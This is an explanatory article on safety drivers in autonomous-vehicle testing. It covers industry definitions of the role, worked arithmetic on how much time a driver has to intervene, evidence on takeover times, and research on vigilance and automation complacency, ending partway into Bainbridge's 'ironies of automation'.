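# Safety drivers in test autonomous vehicles: the duty to intervene, and why it is kept apart from other duties

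## What a safety driver is

A safety driver is a trained person who sits at the controls of an automated vehicle during testing, watches the road and the vehicle's behaviour, and takes over when safety requires it. Companies that develop self-driving vehicles employ safety drivers because they are testing unfinished software on public roads. Industry documents also use the names "in-vehicle fallback test driver" and "safety operator".

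The job looks easy from the outside. In November 2018, Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* described a person sitting with hands loosely on the wheel and a foot just above the pedals, usually next to a colleague with a laptop. In March 2018, an Uber test car had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the crash had led to a review of what companies expected of safety drivers.

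A test vehicle has a safety driver for as long as there is doubt about its automated system. By the time of the Axios report, California and Arizona had allowed Waymo to test without one. In Great Britain, companies can apply from spring 2026 to run commercial services without a safety driver, according to government guidance for the emergency services, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Supervised trials still continue, and in November 2025 the British Standards Institution (BSI) opened a consultation on a new edition of its specification for trials with a safety driver or operator (ISHN, *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation*, 2025).

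### The system and its task

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in 2014. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The "dynamic driving task", as it is formally called, is what a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, noticing, identifying and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time. Some of this work, such as correcting the steering, happens over milliseconds, and some, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap, over seconds. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023)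 takes this division by timescale from earlier research on driver behaviour.

Makers usually design an automated driving system for a particular set of conditions, called its operating domain. These can include types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how they divide driving between person and machine. At Level 0, the person does all of it. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the person still has to watch the road and respond. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system still relies on a person to take over if it fails or is about to leave its operating domain. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a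 stable stop by itself, so it doesn't need a person to take over. A Level 5 system can do the same and has no restricted operating domain.

These levels describe what a manufacturer intends. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could establish a system's level, and that a Level 4 design remains Level 4 on a test vehicle even though a test driver has to supervise it. In a finished Level 4 car, SAE International treats the person in the driver's seat as a passenger while the system is engaged, with no duty to supervise it. A safety driver testing the same system does have that duty, because nobody yet knows whether the design works as intended.

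In everyday use, "disengagement" means any switching off of automated driving. California's testing rules, as they stood in 2019, limited it to cases where a failure of the technology was detected or where safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. But drivers also switch the system off to finish a planned test, leave the operating domain or take a rest, so the number of disengagements in a log does not show how many dangerous errors occurred. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme connected with SAE International, explained the term once and then avoided it in its *Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight Procedures* (2019). "Intervention" is more specific, and BSI defines it as an action, or set of actions, that the safety driver initiates to override automated operation.

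### Why unfinished systems go on public roads

A developer should know whether a vehicle can stop before testing it on public roads. AVSC expects companies to first evaluate a system's behaviour and reliability through tests of its parts, computer simulation and trials on a closed track. These methods test the system only in situations that somebody has thought of beforehand.

Developers cannot list in advance every dangerous situation a car might meet in traffic. BSI distinguishes an edge case, in which one condition takes a rare but plausible value, from a corner case, in which two or more conditions combine in a rare but plausible way. Very low sun might be an edge case, and low sun on a wet road with worn lane markings might be a corner case. A scenario with ten conditions, each of which can take ten values, has ten billion versions, though most are harmless. Peter Rander, then president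 of the developer Argo AI, told Axios that his company wanted the car to "experience life", but responsibly, and that bad things would happen if drivers let it get too close to trouble.

Errors are therefore expected during the test. AVSC advises companies to choose drivers who are interested in new technology but not naively confident in it, and who expect the system to fail. The system can detect some failures, such as a sensor that has stopped working, and sound an alert. But if the software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, it detects no fault and sounds no alert, and the vehicle drives on as if the road were clear. Only someone watching both the road and the vehicle's behaviour can catch that error before it does harm. The other people on the road never agreed to take part in the trial, and much of their protection depends on that person.

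### How the standards define the role

The fifth version of BSI's definition, from April 2023, describes a safety driver as a person at the controls within an automated vehicle who observes the driving environment, enforces the operating domain, recognises challenging situations and detects deviations from expected behaviour. The safety driver must also be ready and able to perform the driving task when necessary for safety, during development, testing or trials, and in accordance with the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

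BSI's *Safety driver* (2023), an online entry for the term, gives earlier wordings of the definition. In January 2020, BSI described a "human operative" who was "ready and able to intervene in the dynamic driving task". In the second version, the person had to be ready and able to "deliver the full function of the dynamic driving task". The entry dates this version to June 2020, while the full vocabulary dates it to May.

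Read literally, the January wording includes a person whose only control is a stop button, since pressing it intervenes in the driving task. Stopping is the right response to many errors, but stopping in a fast lane or on a level crossing creates a new danger. Under the later wording, the person must be able to steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic for as long as necessary, perhaps for the rest of the trip. They therefore need a full set of controls within reach and the skill to use them. They must also already know what is happening around the vehicle, because nobody can take over the whole driving task immediately without that knowledge. In 2023 BSI dropped the words "full function of", which seems to change little, as its definition of the driving task already covers steering, speed, and detecting and responding to events.

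In the second version, BSI also tied the role to testing and to the safety case, and gave the safety driver the job of enforcing the limits of the operating domain. SAE International expects finished Level 3 and Level 4 systems to enforce those limits themselves. A developer cannot yet count on that during testing, so a person has to notice when it starts to rain or the route leads on to the wrong kind of road.

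BSI withdrew the fifth version in March 2025 and now offers a sixth, which takes account of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The 2023 wording has spread beyond Britain. FAME's *Safety driver* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, adopts it as the current consensus and lists "safety operator" as a synonym.

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) gives a definition similar to BSI's. It defines a "fallback test driver" as a person with special training and skill in supervising prototype vehicles in traffic. An "in-vehicle" fallback test driver must be able to respond safely to unexpected behaviour, including in hazardous situations, using the vehicle's own brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector. After taking over the complete driving task, he or she becomes a conventional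 test driver. SAE International is stricter than BSI about the controls but says less about the operating domain. Its guidance covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 and excludes remote drivers, on the ground that too little was known about that kind of testing.

### "Sole responsibility"

These definitions set out what a safety driver must be able to do, but not what else a company may ask of the same person during a drive. AVSC addressed this in November 2019, stating that ensuring the safe operation of the vehicle under test is the driver's "sole responsibility" whenever the automated driving system is performing the driving task. When the system is off, the person has the same duties as an ordinary driver.

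AVSC divides the safety driver's responsibility into two functions, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. To anticipate failures, the driver has to know how the system detects objects and plans its path, where its sensors are weak, how mature the software is and what the day's test involves. A driver who knows that the system has trouble with a certain kind of junction can prepare on the approach, rather than starting to react only when the vehicle is already doing the wrong thing. The time left to control the vehicle therefore depends largely on how well the driver anticipated the failure.

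By "sole responsibility", AVSC means that the driver has this one responsibility and no other, not that the driver alone answers for safety. The rest of its guidance assigns many duties to the testing organisation, including selecting and training drivers, briefing them on known limitations and setting their working hours. BSI's reference to the safety case supports this reading, since somebody else has to make the argument for safety that the driver works within. The distinction matters after a crash, when people may be tempted to use a rule about how to arrange the work to decide whom to blame.

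AVSC describes its guidance as voluntary and as criteria its members commonly agree on, so the statement is good evidence of what developers were prepared to endorse in public. It is not a law or an experimental finding, and it is much weaker evidence that the rule works or that companies follow it.

### Neighbouring roles

Other people also sit in vehicles with some automation, and confusing them with safety drivers leads to wrong expectations about how much attention each must pay. The roles differ in who drives, who watches, and whether the person can count on a warning.

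| Person | Who drives | Who watches the road | Does a warning come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | The person | The person | No |
| Driver using assistance (Levels 1 and 2) | Person and system share the task | The person, with limited help from the system | The person must not wait for one |
| Level 3 user | The system, until the person takes over | The system | Yes, except for evident vehicle failures |
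| Safety driver | The system under test, until the person takes over | The person, whatever the system detects | The person must not wait for one |
| Engineer or co-driver on board | Neither steers nor brakes | Mainly the system's state, and the road as a second pair of eyes | May give one to the safety driver |

SAE International observes that ordinary drivers do not watch the road continuously, but sample the scene well enough to drive competently while they tune a radio or adjust the heating. They also know what their car is about to do because they control it. A safety driver has to infer the vehicle's next move from its behaviour and compare it with what the road requires, which is extra work even when nothing goes wrong.

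The role most similar to a safety driver's is that of an owner supervising a car with Level 2 driver assistance. The car steers and controls its speed, while the owner watches and intervenes when necessary, without waiting for an alert. But a Level 2 system is designed to detect and respond to only some events, so it always needs a human driver. A safety driver is a trained member of a test operation and supervises a prototype that its makers want to handle everything within its operating domain. Research on people who supervise Level 2 cars is probably still relevant to safety drivers because the roles are similar.

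The user of a Level 3 car need not supervise the system but must be receptive to its request to take over. SAE International compares this to a telephone, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If a radar sensor fails, for instance, the car issues the request, slows down and continues in the meantime. Some mechanical failures trigger no request, and then the user must respond to what anyone would feel, such as the pull of a burst tyre. A safety driver in a prototype of the same car cannot rely on the request, because whether it comes in time is one of the things being tested. SAE International therefore calls the Level 3 user "fallback-ready" and the person who oversees a prototype a "fallback test driver".

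The engineer on board has a different job from the safety driver. According to Axios, the engineer typically sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the computing system and annotating the drive, and the two people often swapped places. Whoever is in the driver's seat is the safety driver at that time, so one person may do both jobs in a day. AVSC recommends having a second person during early testing so that the driver can concentrate on safety, and it wants either person to be free to voice a concern. The driver still cannot rely on the engineer to give a warning.

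Axios also described safety drivers as the researchers' eyes and ears, who chronicle every encounter on the road. This fairly explains why developers value them, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives them one responsibility. Developers want notes, passengers want answers, and a second person in the car costs money, so leaving all such work to others needs a justification. "Safety matters most" is not enough, since ordinary drivers use the radio and hold conversations without being thought reckless. "Sole responsibility" is justified only if three conditions hold. Interventions must leave so little time that a few seconds of divided attention can decide the outcome. Watching a mostly reliable machine must be hard enough that people do it noticeably worse when given small additional tasks. And a person relieved of those tasks must be able to do the job that remains, since otherwise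 the rule protects nobody and only settles in advance who will be blamed.

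## Intervening: the steps, the time available and the decision to act

Whether a safety driver can take on any other duty depends partly on how much time there is to intervene. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of that time for a given road and speed, and for two decades researchers have timed how quickly people take over from automated cars. The estimates and the measured times are hard to compare, because most of the experiments gave people a warning and a safety driver often has none.

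### The steps of an intervention

Suppose a test car is travelling along a city road at 40 mph and a delivery van has stopped in its lane. To intervene, the safety driver has to see the van, predict how the automated system will respond, notice that it is not responding that way, decide to act, move hands and feet to the controls, and then brake or steer.

An ordinary driver approaching the same van also sees it, decides what to do, moves a foot and brakes. But ordinary drivers control the car themselves, so they don't have to predict what it will do and then check whether it does it. The job most like a safety driver's is a driving instructor's, which includes guessing whether the learner has seen the van.

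To predict well what the car will do, a safety driver has to know that particular car and its current software. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China. One said it had taken him about a year to get to know the car. Each software update could make some of that knowledge obsolete, and drivers said the engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed. General warnings didn't always help. One driver's company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but he found it hard to use that information when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He said that being startled once had taught him to handle it better the next time.

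It is better for a driver to get that fright on a closed course. AVSC recommends "fault-injection" training, in which trainers create situations the system cannot handle, or run it in a degraded state, so that the driver practises recognising the problem and taking over. Drivers also practise evasive manoeuvres, such as avoiding an object that suddenly appears. The guidance rules out fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

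Noticing the error is difficult for a different reason. In the example, the driver has to notice that something hasn't happened. Half a second after a car begins to brake gently, at 3 m/s², it is only about 40 centimetres behind where it would have been without braking, and about 3 mph slower, so the view through the windscreen is almost the same whether or not the car is braking. The driver can instead notice that the familiar feeling of slowing down hasn't come, but this is informative only if the driver already had a fairly exact idea of when it should come.

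Researchers call an error without warning a "silent failure". In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six silent failures in a simulator, including a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle and a parked car pulling out. Some drivers saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the system had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was a visible sign of failure. Others saw the car's planned path, both displays or neither. The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, while the planned path did more to increase their trust in the system.

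This suggests that a display could make a safety driver's job easier by showing that the system has missed a pedestrian before the car fails to brake. But the participants used ordinary driver assistance, and they rated their own awareness. A box on the display also shows only that the system has detected something, and the car may still respond to it wrongly.

### How much time there is

A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, a system that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² has to start about 53 metres before the van. Hard braking at 7 m/s² needs about 23 metres. The safety driver can first see that the system has failed when the car passes the 53-metre point without slowing, and must be braking hard by the 23-metre point. The car covers the 30 metres between these points in about 1.7 seconds.

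For a speed *v*, a normal deceleration *a* and a hard deceleration *b*, the time available is (*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*).

| Situation | Normal braking starts | Hard braking must start | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph, system normally brakes at 3 m/s² | 53 m | 23 m | 1.7 s |
| Same, but on a wet road where hard braking gives only 5 m/s² | 53 m | 32 m | 1.2 s |
| Same dry road, but system normally brakes at 2 m/s² | 80 m | 23 m | 3.2 s |
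| Same dry road, but system normally brakes at 4 m/s² | 40 m | 23 m | 1.0 s |
| 25 mph, system normally brakes at 3 m/s² | 21 m | 9 m | 1.1 s |
| 65 mph, system normally brakes at 3 m/s² | 141 m | 60 m | 2.8 s |

The time a safety driver has to notice an error of this kind depends heavily on the system's normal driving style. A car that habitually brakes early and gently gives the driver three times as long as one that brakes late and firmly. The driver also has less time at low speed, such as on a town route, because normal braking starts so close to the obstacle, although a collision at 25 mph is less severe than one at 65 mph.

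Even a short delay in braking greatly increases the speed of impact. A driver who starts braking half a second after the 23-metre point hits the van at about 25 mph, and one who is a full second late hits it at about 35 mph, having slowed by only 5 mph. Both speeds are underestimates, because they are calculated as if the brakes reached full force at once. The driver's foot has to move to the pedal and the brake pressure has to build up, both within the 1.7 seconds.

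Safety drivers can also easily overestimate the time they have. At the 53-metre point the van is still three seconds away, but the last 1.3 of those seconds are needed for stopping, so the driver has less time to wait and see than it may seem.

A driver who spots the van from 150 metres has more than five seconds before the system should brake, enough to work out what it should do and hold a foot over the pedal. The driver then needs the 1.7 seconds only to notice that the system hasn't braked, decide to intervene and press the pedal. A driver who looks up from something else at the 53-metre point has to do everything in the same 1.7 seconds. If the driver begins a two-second glance at a laptop at that point, it is too late to stop by the time the glance ends.

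The other way is to steer. Moving the car two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, or 16 metres of road at 40 mph, so a driver who can no longer stop in time may still be able to go round the van. But this works only if the next lane is empty and the driver already knows it is.

Drivers get much less warning of some hazards. A pedestrian hidden behind the van may step out when the car is already close, and the driver's only early sign is the van. In three of the simulator scenarios by Wang and colleagues, the hazard was hidden, but a roadside object such as a parked car or an advertising board gave a clue to it from 50 to 70 metres away. At 40 mph, a car covers 70 metres in just under four seconds.

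Sudden wrong steering leaves the driver the least time to intervene. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the system turns the wheel so that the car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², the car reaches the lane marking in 0.9 seconds. To stay in the lane, the driver must be steering back equally hard after about 0.6 seconds. The car moves only 4 centimetres in the first 0.2 seconds, so the driver has very little to see, and no obstacle ahead to prepare for. A driver with their hands on the wheel can feel it turn, but one with their hands in their lap will probably have left the lane before starting to correct.

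Tests with real vehicles have produced similar margins. According to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one vehicle issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. A person who waited for the request would have had about half a second to respond, so a warning hardly helps with this kind of error.

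### How quickly people take over

Most researchers measure "takeover time", which usually runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and note that researchers commonly define this first use as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. Takeover time therefore starts after the car has alerted the driver and ends before the car has slowed down much.

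In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take control of a simulated car whenever it prompted them, sometimes while they were monitoring the system and sometimes while they were reading a newspaper. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) adds that the car was travelling at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions and prompted them at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

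The figure of 25.7 seconds was recorded when nothing dangerous was happening and nobody had a reason to hurry, so it does not show how long a person needs to brake for a stopped van. For safety drivers, the spread of times is the more useful finding. Eriksson and Stanton warned designers against planning for the average driver, and the same warning applies to anyone who plans a test assuming that its safety drivers will react in an average time.

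The largest collection of results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment in which the car gave people a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds when a collision was no more than 8 seconds away or the researchers had told people to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. People with more time take longer, checking their mirrors or settling into their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so.

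Even 2.25 seconds is too long for the van example. But the participants in these studies started with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and many were busy with something else. The comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made within individual experiments give a better idea of how a safety driver might differ:

- People were about 1 second faster the second time they took over than the first.
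- They were about 0.5 seconds faster when they could anticipate the request, although only a few studies tested this.
- They were about 1.3 seconds slower when they had been holding a device such as a phone.
- They were about 0.6 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one.

A trained safety driver with empty hands, who expects the system to fail, has most of these advantages but loses the last one whenever the failure is silent. Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, also concluded that silent failures significantly affect takeover time. The evidence on this point is thinner than the size of the collection suggests, because only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The averages also exclude people who never reacted, although they would matter most in traffic.

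Data on actual safety drivers come from the reports that companies testing in California had to file with the state. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first set, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times for 652 system failures, averaging about 0.83 seconds at both companies. This is far quicker than the simulator results, and at first sight fits easily within 1.7 seconds.

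California's rule measured the time from when the car alerted the driver to a failure until the driver had manual control. As Dixit and colleagues point out, this leaves out the time the driver needed to perceive the problem. The measure describes how fast a prepared person responds to an alarm. When drivers took over on their own initiative, there was no alert to measure from.

A crude estimate for a silent failure might add the 0.6 seconds that people lose without a request to the California drivers' 0.83 seconds, giving about 1.4 seconds. That leaves 0.3 seconds to spare in the van example but is too long for the steering error. The two figures come from different people in very different conditions, so the sum is unreliable. It is also only an average. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, so a reaction one standard deviation slower than the mean would use up all 1.7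 seconds. Collisions come from the slow responses, and Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long tail of them.

Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust in the system. The correlations were weak (0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google), but they fit what psychologists know about how attention declines when little goes wrong.

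Newer work has begun to examine takeovers on real roads that don't depend on a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. It excludes planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, and analyses the remaining 6,206 clips. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off. A log that records only when the assistance switched off will therefore often show the driver intervening later than they did.

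Taking over did not immediately make the situation safer. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They measured "time to collision", the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Much of a driver's 1.7 seconds could therefore pass with the driver officially in control and the gap still shrinking.

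These drivers were ordinary owners, and many of the takeovers were probably unhurried, so the 1.2 seconds does not measure what a trained driver can do in an emergency. The collection also has no clips of drivers who should have intervened but never did. None of this research timed trained safety drivers from the moment a silent failure became visible, which is the figure a test organisation would most like to have. The best estimate from the available evidence is that an attentive and well-prepared driver can usually intervene in time in the van example, with little time to spare.

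### When to act

At the 53-metre point, the driver can't yet tell whether the system has failed or is just braking a little later than usual. If its normal braking varies between 3 and 3.5 m/s², it will sometimes start at 53 metres and sometimes at 46. A driver who waits to rule out normal late braking uses up 0.4 seconds, about a quarter of the time available.

The driver therefore needs a threshold, a level of suspicion at which to take over. If it is low, the driver will often take over when the system was about to respond correctly. Raising it makes these unneeded takeovers rarer, but the driver will also fail to intervene in more of the real errors.

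Decision theory gives a threshold for taking over. Let *p* be the probability that the system will fail to respond, and let *M* and *F* measure how bad a missed intervention and an unneeded takeover would be. At the last moment when the driver can act, it is better to take over whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is a thousand times as bad as an unneeded takeover, the driver should take over when the probability of failure is above about one in a thousand, even if the system will probably brake.

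Earlier in the approach, waiting is somewhat useful because the next half-second may show that the car is slowing after all. Waiting stops being useful as the car nears the 23-metre point. A sensible driver can therefore tolerate less doubt as the car gets closer to the van, and eventually hardly any.

In an invented example, test cars approach stopped vehicles 100,000 times, and the system fails in 100 of those approaches. A driver who acts at the first suspicion prevents 95 collisions and takes over unnecessarily 2,000 times. A driver who waits another half-second takes over unnecessarily only 200 times, but has 1.2 seconds to stop the car instead of 1.7 and prevents 80 collisions. Waiting therefore avoids 1,800 unneeded takeovers but allows 15 more collisions. It is better only if a collision is less than 120 times as bad as an unneeded takeover, which is hard to believe when the obstacle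 might be a person.

Drivers seem to judge the system by comparing it with their own driving, not by calculating probabilities. Wang and Zhou fitted a mathematical model to the way drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate what a human driver would have done in the second before, while the assistance was still driving. Disengagement was more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more sharply than the simulated human would have. This is only an association, but it suggests a usable rule for safety drivers, which is to brake if they would already be braking in their own driving. The rule is easy to remember and doesn't require the driver to guess what the software is about to do. However, it will produce unneeded takeovers if the system is designed to brake later than people do, and a driver who habitually brakes late will apply it too late.

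Companies set different thresholds for taking over. Some of the drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed were told to take over as soon as anything felt wrong, while others worked for companies that wanted them to be less sensitive, to get better data. The drivers said that they followed these instructions when the risk was low and ignored them in an emergency. Of the 26 drivers, 21 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the system's decision might be right. This is somewhat reassuring, but drivers must recognise an emergency before they can respond to it, and they may recognise it late if the company's instructions have taught them to wait.

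### "If in doubt, take over"

There are good reasons to set a low threshold for intervening in tests on public roads. Missing a necessary intervention does far more harm than making an unnecessary one, and much of that harm falls on people outside the car. The driver also cannot reliably estimate how likely the system is to fail, particularly after an update, and so could not use a rule that depends on a fine judgement of probability. A cautious rule also saves time, because a driver who has already decided to intervene when in doubt no longer has to weigh up the decision during the 1.7 seconds.

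AVSC similarly recommends training that helps drivers to recognise limitations and take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition". According to Dixit and colleagues, the early Californian test drivers were also free to take over as often as they felt necessary, for reasons that included the comfort of the ride and the erratic behaviour of other road users.

Acting early also allows gentler braking. A driver who takes over at 53 metres can stop comfortably, braking at 3 m/s², while one who waits until 23 metres has to brake as hard as the car allows. Hard braking can itself be dangerous because the vehicle behind may not stop in time, and some takeovers do cause crashes. Drivers therefore shouldn't treat "if in doubt, take over" as an instruction to brake hard. Often they need only to take control, slow down a little and look again.

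This caution means the developer loses data. Most of the systems that Chu and colleagues' interviewees had worked with shut down once the driver took over, so nobody could see what the car would have done next. It might have braked a moment later, or it might have hit the van. An engineer needs to know which to judge whether the software has a fault, but the early takeover has removed the most direct evidence. One interviewee said his company wanted fewer takeovers because, if the driver takes over immediately, nobody finds out exactly what the abnormal reaction is.

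The problem is most serious late in development. A company that wants to remove the safety driver must show that the system can handle difficult situations alone. If drivers take over early in every difficult situation, the company may drive many miles and still have little evidence about the cases that matter most.

Developers can estimate what would have happened without a takeover by replaying the situation in a simulator. Dixit and colleagues report that Google did this for 69 takeovers its drivers had made for safety reasons. In 13 of them, the simulation ended in a collision. The other 56 involved different safety problems, such as misreading traffic lights or failing to yield properly to pedestrians and cyclists. On these figures, fewer than one in five of the takeovers prevented a crash. That doesn't make the rest unnecessary, since a car that fails to yield to a pedestrian has made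 a dangerous error even if the pedestrian manages to step back.

A simulation is weaker evidence than the real event, because its result depends on assumptions about how the other road users would have behaved. The developer can also rebuild the scene on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, and let the system finish its response. Companies test on public roads because they cannot think of every situation in advance. Once a driver has taken over, the developer knows about the situation and has the car's recording of the approach, the road layout and the movements of everyone nearby. The developer still lacks the system's final response, but it can study that without putting a member of the public in front of the car.

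## Attention: why watching a reliable system is hard

In the van example, 1.7 seconds is enough only for a driver who is already watching the road and accepts that the car might not brake. A driver can fall short of this in several ways, and people tend to call all of them "distraction". But often nothing has drawn the driver's attention away, so the problem can't be solved by removing a distraction.

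### Four lapses with one name

Suppose the driver fails to brake for the van. They may have been half asleep or looking at something else. They may have been looking at the van but thinking about something else, and so failed to notice that it had stopped. Or they may have seen that it had stopped and expected the car to respond.

| Lapse | What the driver does as the car nears the van | What a ban on phones can do |
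|---|---|---|
| Looking away | Looks at a screen, the scenery or the dashboard | Removes one attraction and leaves the rest |
| Looking without noticing | Faces the van while thinking about something else | Prevents phone conversations, but not daydreaming |
| Drowsiness | Blinks slowly, nods or reacts late | Almost nothing |
| Trusting the system to cope | Sees the van and waits for the car to brake | Nothing |

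A ban on phones is sensible, but it prevents only part of the first lapse and a little of the second. A Volvo experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) gives some idea of the lapses that remain. Thirty employees supervised a car as it drove itself around a test track for half an hour, under instructions not to use a phone or do anything else that took too much attention from the driving. All 30 looked away from the car's path for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away, or closed their eyes, for more than eight. At its usual speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 155 metres in eight seconds. The longest lapse lasted 39.6 seconds, which the participant spent looking at the centre of the steering wheel. Another participant was asleep when the car reached an obstacle.

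The experiment had no comparison group with phones, so it cannot show how much the ban helped. It does show that people without phones still stop looking at the road. A camera facing the driver can detect some lapses, such as long glances away from the road and drooping eyelids, but a driver who is daydreaming or trusts the system too much looks much like an attentive one.

### The vigilance decrement

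During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators searching for submarines missed signals they could see. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one every second. The person watching had to press a key whenever it took a step of double length, which happened 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, among about 1,800 ordinary steps. Each session lasted two hours.

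The servicemen who took the test missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The double steps were no harder to see at the end than at the beginning, so eyesight was not the problem. Most of the decline came early, so it can set in before a long shift wears a person out.

Psychologists disagree about why watching is hard. The "underload" account is that watching is so monotonous that people get bored and their attention drifts. The "overload" account is that watching for rare signals is hard mental work that uses up a limited resource faster than people can restore it. If boredom is the problem, people should do better when there is more to watch, whereas if exhaustion is the problem, they should do worse. Only the underload account offers much support for the argument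 that a small extra task would keep a safety driver alert.

A safety driver's job resembles the clock test in that the important events are rare and unpredictable, and often come without an alert. But a street is more interesting than a blank dial and gives the driver more reason to stay awake. The driver must also make a harder judgement than whether a pointer has jumped too far. So the clock experiments alone cannot show how fast a safety driver's attention would decline.

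### Automation complacency

In Mackworth's test, nobody else watched the clock. A safety driver supervises a system that also monitors the road and responds correctly to nearly everything on it, so the driver could reasonably question the need to check each time. Psychologists have studied what happens when people stop checking.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the system normally detected the fault and reset the gauge. When it failed to detect the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. An earlier report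 on this line of work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the design in detail for a group of 24.

The gauges went wrong 16 times in every ten minutes. For some participants, the system always caught the same number of these faults, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the system was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

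Participants whose system varied in performance were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose system was constant kept catching few, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes, according to the 1993 paper. Whether the constant system caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. People seem to have stopped checking because the system's performance never changed, even when it was poor. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

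The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. This weakens the result slightly, but it cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because both had the same instructions.

Parasuraman and colleagues also ran the experiment without the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected the faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the system's reliability varied. This directly supports giving a safety driver a single duty, since the complacency appeared only when people had other work. It does not prove that a single duty is enough, because Mackworth's watchers had one task and their performance still declined. Parasuraman's participants also had at least two faults to catch every ten minutes that the automated system had missed,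 which would be an alarming rate in a car on a public road.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explains why jobs like the safety driver's exist. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator is therefore left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

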